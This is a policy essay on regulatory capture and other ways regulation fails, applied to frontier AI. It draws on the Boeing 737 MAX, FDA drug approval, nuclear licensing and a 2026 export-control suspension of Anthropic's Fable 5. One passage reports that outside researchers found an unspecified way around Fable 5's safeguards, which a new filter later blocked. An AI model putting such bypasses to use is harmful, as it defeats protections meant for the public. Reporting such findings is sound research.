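*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how a rule that serves private interests can win sincere support. In the story, which Lee retells in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Legislators might never have passed the ban to protect the bootleggers' profits, but the Baptists gave them a respectable reason to support it.

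The think tank R Street applies the story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere. It also says developers might want protection because the market is competitive. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

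That is a reasonable account of motive, but it has no bearing on whether the Baptists are right. If Sunday drinking did great harm, the ban would be good policy even though it also benefited bootleggers. R Street's remedy is private governance, in which insurers and standards bodies compete to certify models. This could work for faults that hurt customers, but it is much less convincing for severe risks, because extra care against rare disasters attracts few customers.

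### How an industry gains influence

The classic mechanism is a barrier to entry, which even a rule that does some good can create. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's examples: large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators, and many small banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. Small firms are hit harder because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing costs $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on testing, while a challenger with $200 million spends 10%. An exemption for small developers removes most of that burden, but the burden returns when a challenger's models approach the frontier.

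Regulators also depend on the industry for information, because developers know their own models best. Moss and Carpenter report political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that even an honest regulator of a complex industry will tend to favour the companies, because it needs their knowledge to make rules. Such regulation may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it alone, so by McCarty's argument, decisions can look captured when they are not.

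Staff who move between industry and government take knowledge, and perhaps loyalties, with them. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Wilcox (2026) complains in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* that Anthropic has recruited former Biden administration officials, including Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government's AI safety institute. Such hires create an opportunity for influence, but they do not show that anyone made a biased decision.

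An industry can capture officials without offering them jobs if they come to see the world as it does. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture and hold it to the same standard of proof. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if the companies worked to bring it about for their own benefit and at the public's expense.

All these mechanisms can weaken rules as well as tighten them. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when companies make regulation less robust than the law intended or the public interest requires. In one of their examples, federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. They conclude that industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it.

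### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

Experts on AI policy had much the same impression. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

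| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies shape which risks and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, formally or socially |
| Academic capture | 10 | Research depends on companies' money or computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold or select what they disclose |
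| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence officials through the press |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money or favours create goodwill |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send more material than officials can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay the work of rule-making bodies |

Companies set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China and by publishing their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for law. They also liked to argue about technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating the military on its own statistics, which the military knows better and can always produce more of. Two interviewees independently cited Cédric O, a former high-level French official, as an example of staff movement. He co-founded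 the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another thought developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses.

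That last reason no longer holds, since investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public. The counts also show only how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed policy, and the list itself may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before any of today's rules for frontier models applied, so interviewees could not describe how companies treat an agency enforcing them. The study is good evidence of where experts expected influence, but it cannot establish that capture has happened since.

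### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation oversight is the model people most often propose for AI, and it has a well-documented failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' staff for decades because it could never employ enough engineers to examine every part. Under a system it introduced in 2005, the manufacturer selects and manages these employees. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 final report, 39% of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey reported undue pressure. The committee also found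 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions.

Boeing had a strong motive to keep MCAS out of sight. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a settlement with the Justice Department in 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. (A jury later acquitted one of them, the only individual whom prosecutors charged.)

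The case easily meets Carpenter and Moss's first condition, because the FAA's statutory task is safety. The evidence on delegation gives solid support for the second and third. The agency delegated more and more of the work, and Boeing lobbied for a law, signed weeks before the first crash, that made it harder for the FAA to take work back. But Congress also wanted certification to be quick and cheap, and a shortage of engineers would have led to some delegation even without lobbying. Moss and Carpenter describe a similar dispute about the agency that supervised offoffshore oil drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, where voters and legislators had also pushed for what the industry wanted.

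The deception about MCAS is not by itself evidence of capture, because a regulator that believes a lie has failed but has not necessarily been captured. The evidence for corrosive capture of the delegation system is therefore stronger than the evidence that capture caused the crashes. The capture was also weak in the technical sense, since certification as a whole still left passengers much safer than no certification would have. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020 but kept the system.

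An AI regulator would probably be under even more pressure to delegate than the FAA was. The FAA had decades of experience and engineers who could have understood MCAS if someone had described it properly, whereas a new agency would know much less about frontier models than the FAA knew about aircraft. If the developer's employees certify the grid model on the agency's behalf, their careers depend on the company whose release they can delay. Evaluators employed by an outside body don't have that conflict of interest, though they still need the company to show them the relevant information.

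### Companies that ask for mandatory testing

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for binding rules on his own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and auditing. Critics replied within days that the rules would protect Anthropic.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules for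 companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the law and keep newcomers out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside evaluators would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

Critics on the left share some of this suspicion but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes serious harm more likely and asks why the industry should police itself. In his newsletter, Karpf adds that outside monitoring works in banking because the government backs it with serious penalties. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

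For now, the charge of capture fails the second condition, because Congress has not adopted Amodei's proposals and they have therefore not shifted policy. Action by the company is easy to show, because it lobbies openly. The main dispute is over intent, and most critics offer only a motive. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), for instance, asks who stands to benefit most. That is a fair question, but answering it is not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Some accusers also have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of capture charges from companies and investors that would profit from having no rules.

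Some evidence suggests that Anthropic isn't seeking regulation to protect itself from competitors. According to passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei wants any federal law to act mainly as a floor, so that states could impose stricter duties on Anthropic, and he opposed a 2025 attempt to block state laws. A company that wanted only a comfortable national rule would not ask for this. The evidence isn't conclusive, because fifty sets of stricter rules would burden a smaller rival more than a company with a large legal department.

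The text of a bill would provide more evidence. Capture is more likely if Anthropic presses for a coverage threshold that catches weaker competitors without evidence that their models are dangerous, seeks to exempt its own existing models, or seeks to restrict open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) more than the risk justifies. Capture is less likely if the company supports tests by people with no ties to it and a threshold that spares challengers. Internal documents about the purpose of the lobbying would be the best evidence either way. After some years of enforcement, researchers could also check whether the rules had kept capable new developers out without making anybody safer.

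### The campaign for a single federal rule

The opposite charge concerns companies that want one light national rule to replace state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that Matt Schruers heads, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

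The campaign has often lost. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. The White House has been more receptive. A December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

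This case at least involves a shift in policy. Whether the shift runs against the public interest depends on what replaces the state laws. Companies do have to follow many different laws, and one good national rule could protect people just as well at a lower cost. If the federal government removes state duties on severe risks and puts nothing comparable in their place, the case for corrosive capture becomes much stronger, especially as the Senate had rejected the same idea almost unanimously. A critic would also need evidence, such as drafts or records of meetings, that the industry caused a good part of the change, because an administration that dislikes regulation might have signed the order without any lobbying.

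Congress could test what the companies want by proposing a single national rule as strict as the strongest state law. Companies that object to the number of different laws should accept it, while those that want weaker duties should refuse. CCIA has not faced that choice, but Broadband Breakfast asks whether the group would accept a federal floor. Refusing a floor would reveal less about CCIA's motives, because state laws could still differ.

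### Remedies and their effects

Some remedies target individual officials, such as cooling-off periods, which bar them from taking certain industry jobs for some time after leaving government. The patent study suggests that the underlying problem is real, but the economists Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that American utility commissioners in states with such restrictions had less expertise and served shorter terms. The same effect would be a serious problem for an AI regulator, because few people understand frontier models and companies pay them very well. A long ban combined with an ordinary government salary might protect an agency from industry influence but leave it without experts.

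Funding that does not depend on the companies removes another source of pressure. If five developers supply most of an agency's budget, the agency has a reason to keep each of them content. The effect is hard to measure. America's drug regulator began collecting fees from companies in 1992 and accepted deadlines for its reviews at the same time, so researchers cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for the wider field, which makes sense given how many of their interviews touched on academic dependence. An agency cannot get an independent second opinion from university researchers who need a developer's computers.

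Public-interest groups can counter industry influence if they have real access. Moss and Carpenter report research by Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, who found that programmes giving consumers a formal voice in regulation worked best when the representatives had a clear common purpose, expertise and public legitimacy. In AI, representatives would also need to see confidential evidence. A group that reads only the published summary of the grid model's tests cannot tell whether the company left out the worst result.

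A company finds it harder to win over several regulators than one. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in a formal model that dividing information among regulators raises the cost of collusion. McCarty's work suggests that dividing oversight can backfire when regulators lack knowledge, because two small agencies may each depend on the industry more than one large agency would. Banks have also chosen their legal form to get the least rigorous supervisor. A second regulator therefore helps most if it has its own experts and the company cannot choose which of the two oversees it. If states could add to a federal minimum standard, companies could not choose between state and federal oversight, but most states would struggle to have their own experts.

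Courts provide another check, and judges with lifetime tenure are harder to influence than most officials. They can strike down an agency decision that has no evidence behind it, but only after the agency has acted and someone with the legal right to sue has done so. By then, the company may have released the frontier model in question.

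## Other ways regulation fails

Regulation can also fail when officials are honest and independent of industry. They may not know enough, act at the wrong time, demand too much proof, drift into other tasks, make people feel safer than they are, or use their power arbitrarily. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not prevent another.

### Ignorance of the facts

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on never reaches any central office. It consists of local details, such as which machine is idle this week, that change faster than anyone could report them. Prices let people respond to these details without collecting them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. An official who replaces their decisions with a single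 rule loses that information, a difficulty economists call the knowledge problem.

Suppose a regulator orders the developer of the power-grid model to block every question about the software that controls substations. Attackers lose a tool, but so do the utility engineers who use the model to find flaws in that software. The regulator doesn't know how many people are in each group or how much each gains from the model, and may never find out.

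Hayek's argument applies less to severe risk itself. Tin has a price because people buy it, but no market prices a small chance of disaster for strangers. Hayek accepted some safety rules, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that banning certain poisonous substances was compatible with competition. The knowledge problem is therefore a good reason to distrust a regulator's estimate of what a rule will cost, but not a good reason to leave the hazard to the market.

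### Rules that come too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for regulators. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

The European Union's AI Act illustrates the first half of this dilemma. When the Commission proposed it in April 2021, it organised the Act around particular uses and said almost nothing about general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add separate rules for these models. Leaded petrol illustrates the second half. It went on sale in 1923, and health experts warned about it at a federal conference in 1925, but the United States did not ban it for ordinary road vehicles until 1996.

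Collingridge recommended choosing policies that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes show up quickly. Amodei says Anthropic followed similar reasoning in 2023 and 2024, when it favoured disclosure laws because detailed rules might have missed the real risks. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding tests. Starting with disclosure and moving to binding tests later is sensible, although it also suited a young company that was not ready for heavy regulation. But disclosure produces evidence gradually, and a first disaster could happen before legislators are persuaded.

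### Excessive caution and the record of drug approval

An official who reviews products can make the mistake of approving a harmful one or delaying a good one. If the official approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, their lawyers can find the file, and a congressional committee can ask who signed it. If the official delays a good drug, some patients die of their disease, and their families seldom know that a treatment was waiting for approval. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained in 1974 that he could find no congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too numerous to count. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore ask for more proof than the public interest requires, even if no company has influenced them.

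The FDA's response to AIDS was the exception, and it fits this explanation. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and they protested outside the agency's headquarters. It created faster routes to approval within a few years.

In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked as well as that it was safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate the law's net effect on patients. From the earlier trend he predicted about 41 new drugs a year after the law, but companies introduced about 16. He found little evidence that the missing drugs were mainly ineffective ones, and he estimated that the net loss to patients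 was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their prescriptions.

Later work supports only part of this. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the new requirements were lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had other causes; researchers may have already made the easier discoveries. The remaining difference suggests the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Peltzman also seems to have underestimated how many drugs did not work. When the FDA reviewed products from before 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective.

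In 1992 the FDA accepted fees and deadlines that made it faster without changing the standard of proof. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper bound for the life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe was 56,000 years.

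The deadlines seem to have created safety problems of their own. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the result is what one would expect if reviewers were rushing.

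The right amount of caution also varies from case to case. A conventional drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They would accept a 24–28% chance of passing a useless drug for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, but only a 1.2–1.5% chance for prostate cancer.

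A regulator of frontier models would hear more complaints about delay than the FDA does, since a few rich developers know what each lost week costs them. Their complaints might correct the bias towards caution, or they might make officials too permissive. The hospitals that could have used the grid model to repair their own systems would still not complain, because they would not know what they had missed.

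### Nuclear licensing and the cost of changing rules

Critics of regulation often cite American nuclear power as an industry that caution made unaffordable. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), reported that 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that the median reactor licensed to operate after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 took 2.2 times as long to build as the earlier ones and cost 2.8 times as much.

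In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen, a strong supporter of nuclear power, estimated that changing regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation. Regulators kept adding requirements during construction, so contractors had to tear out finished work while the owners paid interest on their loans. Plants of a given size also came to need about 41% more steel and 50% more piping during the 1970s.

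Other researchers give regulation a smaller share of the blame. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Regulation still bears some of the blame for the soft factors, because some of the supervision was there to satisfy inspectors.

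The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are better evidence against Cohen. They received their licences in 2012 under a procedure meant to settle design questions before construction. The project's cost still rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion, and the second reactor opened in 2024, about seven years late. The builders had started with incomplete designs, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

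Regulation probably accounts for a substantial part of nuclear power's higher costs, but nobody has isolated how much. There is clearer evidence that changing the rules during construction costs more than setting strict rules beforehand. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a new testing requirement imposed halfway through a training run that has already cost billions. The high cost of nuclear power also led to deaths when coal was burned in place of abandoned reactors, though nobody could identify the individual victims. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution.

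### How aviation became safe

Commercial aviation, by contrast, became cheap, common and extremely safe under strict safety regulation. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Barnett and Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977.

Part of the explanation is that pilots report their mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had misread the same approach weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead and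 removed the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

Aviation safety also relies on independent investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board has been fully separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. It cannot write rules or impose fines, so it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend when it examines what the FAA did. Courts cannot use its conclusions about the cause of an accident in lawsuits for damages.

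Safety regulators also had a narrow aim. A different agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and routes until Congress began to deregulate them in 1978. Congress abolished the board at the end of 1984, and flying kept getting safer. But the FAA also had a duty to promote aviation, which Congress removed in 1996 after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

Regulation is only one reason flying became safer. Jet engines, simulators and ground-proximity alarms also helped, and airlines have an incentive to prevent crashes because they lose customers after one. Incident reports help only if somebody acts on them. After a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, investigators found 85 serious near misses around the same airport in data that the FAA already held. The FAA's reliance on Boeing in certifying the 737 MAX is another exception to its good record.

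Confidential incident reports are probably the easiest part to copy for frontier AI. A developer's staff could describe a failed safeguard to a body that cannot punish them, and other developers could check their own models for the same fault.

### Growth beyond the original purpose

A regulator's work can also expand beyond its original purpose. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a "detailed statement" of the environmental effects of major projects. An appeals court applied the duty strictly to nuclear licensing in 1971, and opponents of other projects learned to sue over anything a statement left out, so officials protected themselves by adding more. By the 2010s, the average final statement was 661 pages long and the average process took four and a half years, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

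A frontier AI regulator would be an attractive place to assign additional tasks because it would already have access to the models. Officials who test the grid model for cyberattacks could also check it for political bias or its effect on jobs. These checks may be worthwhile, and a legislature can openly decide to add them. Regulation fails when tasks accumulate without anyone weighing the drawbacks, or when an agency interprets an old power too broadly in order to cover something new.

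### False assurance

Official approval can do harm when people trust it more than they should and take less care as a result. Credit ratings had this effect before the financial crisis of 2008. From 1975 American regulators used the ratings of a few recognised agencies to judge how safe a financial firm's investments were, and many investors relied on the same ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a conflict of interest. The agencies' models also relied on data from decades in which house prices had not fallen nationwide.

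Tests of frontier models are similarly limited, because a good result shows only that the testers did not find a dangerous ability or a way around the safeguards in the time they had. Buyers and officials may hear only that the model passed. The approval can also weaken other protections, for instance if a court accepts it as proof that the developer took reasonable care.

Something like this may have happened in June 2026 with Fable 5, a general-purpose Anthropic model. A person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald. Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user.

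### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Officials use their discretion arbitrarily when they decide without known standards, without giving reasons, or for reasons unrelated to the law's purpose. The Fable 5 order is the clearest example so far in the regulation of frontier models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use for cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official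 had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The department used export control law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, and a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technology. Neither fits well, because the order covered foreigners from every country, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

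Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis at least plausible, because controlled "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. He also notes that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reported that Legion LegalTech, an American firm with Canadian developers, challenged the order in court.

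The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said this workaround made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and wanted the model withdrawn within 90 minutes.

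Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that the technique had exposed some software flaws and produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but other researchers could check it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the original letter, he wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter, which by its own account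 blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

The government can reasonably say that it acted quickly on a credible warning and got a stronger safeguard within three weeks. Officials sometimes have to act in an emergency before they know everything, but they should at least be able to say what they are looking for. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the standard he had applied, the evidence, and the conditions for lifting the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models could do the same things. A regulator with a proper procedure would have answered most of these questions before issuing the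 order.

Whether politics played a part is harder to establish. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. A divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

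However, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, so Anthropic was not the only company to face restrictions. The evidence does not prove a political motive. But without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether a restriction was motivated by security or a grudge, and other companies cannot know what they must do to keep their models on the market.

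### The White House letter against Utah's HB 286

Four months before the Fable order, the same administration opposed HB 286, a mild state bill on frontier AI by Doug Fiefia. The bill used the same compute threshold as California and New York, and placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Some of them would also have needed a plan to protect children who used their chatbots. A House committee backed the bill 8–0 on 27 January.

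On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called the bill "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gave no further reasons. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had mentioned national security without explaining the connection, according to KUER (2026). The president's December 2025 executive order had exempted child safety from his campaign against state AI laws. The bill never received a final vote.

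Melissa McKay, a Utah campaigner, said the memo had doomed the bill, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The timing makes this less certain, because FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) records that the House had already set the bill aside on 5 February, a week before the memo. The memo may have stopped the bill from coming back, but it cannot have caused the House to set it aside.

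This is a weaker example of arbitrary power than the Fable order. The White House had no authority to block the bill, Utah's legislators could have ignored the memo, and governments often lobby one another. But a sponsor cannot amend a bill to meet an unexplained objection. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials also pressed legislators in other Republican states to change their AI bills. A developer that watched the administration resist a duty to publish safety plans in February would hardly have expected it to shut down a frontier model in June.

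### What a narrow scope can fix

Many proposals for frontier AI limit the rules to a few severe risks and a few developers, which reduces the harm from most mistakes. An overcautious official has the same reasons to delay, but the delay affects a handful of models instead of every company that uses AI. Legislators can also correct a short rule sooner if they passed it too early. However, a narrow rule can come too late just as easily as a broad one.

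A narrow statute also makes it harder for an agency to expand its purpose. If the law lists the risks that justify an order, such as the four Amodei proposes, a company can go to court when the agency acts on a fifth. The list has to be precise, since the term "emerging technology" was broad enough for the Commerce Department to apply it to a chatbot.

Regulators can still fail through ignorance under targeted oversight, because they have less experience with severe risks than with any other part of AI. A specialised agency can hire better experts, but it can't study accidents that haven't happened. Incident reports help, as they did in aviation, and so does a duty to hear from the company before acting against it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the judge in the Pentagon case found that officials had misunderstood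 how Anthropic's technology worked, and that the company could easily have corrected them if they had asked.

A narrow law may even make false assurance worse, since customers could assume that an AI system that passed tests for four risks is safe in general. A regulator can reduce this confusion by publishing which risks it did not test for.

Favouritism is also easier when a law covers few companies. If a rule applies to five developers rather than ten thousand firms, officials can tell which company each decision will hurt and can more easily target it. The order of 12 June named only two models, both from the same company. Published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal protect against favouritism.

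## Weighing severe risks against the costs of regulation

Flawed regulation can still be worth having, and well-run regulation can cost more than it saves. The simplest test compares the harm that oversight can be expected to prevent each year with its yearly cost. Oversight is worth having when

p × e × L > C

where p is the chance of the harm in a given year, e is the share of that chance which oversight removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the full yearly cost of the rules. C includes lawyers and inspectors, but also useful products that arrive late or never.

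### The break-even test

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a broad set of rules costs $20 billion a year. If the rules remove half the risk, they break even when the chance of disaster without them is 0.4% a year, or one in 250. If industry captures the regulator and the rules remove only a tenth of the risk, that chance has to reach 2%. Narrow rules that remove the same share of the risk for $2 billion a year would break even at a tenth of these probabilities.

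| Yearly cost of the rules | Break-even p if they remove half the risk | Break-even p if they remove a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.4% | 2% |
| $2 billion | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The earlier example of the trillion-dollar developer assumed a 0.1% chance of disaster. At that probability, the broad rules fail the test even if they work well. The narrow rules prevent $5 billion of expected harm if they work well, but only $1 billion if industry has captured them, which is less than they cost.

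Preventing smaller disasters would not justify the cost of even the narrow rules. Halving the risk of a $1 billion accident, the lower end of California's definition, would save only $0.5 billion a year even if the accident would otherwise happen every year. The case for spending billions on oversight therefore depends on rare, enormous disasters, for which there is the least evidence.

### Disagreement about the probability

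The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Severe AI risk has no such record or exact model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who puts p at 0.01% will reject every option in the table, while someone who puts it at 3% will accept them all.

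They are right that nobody knows p, but a government that declines to regulate is also implicitly relying on a view of p. If effective rules cost $2 billion, refusing them makes financial sense only if p is below 0.04%. The formula is therefore more useful for working out what each position assumes about p than for deciding which position is right.

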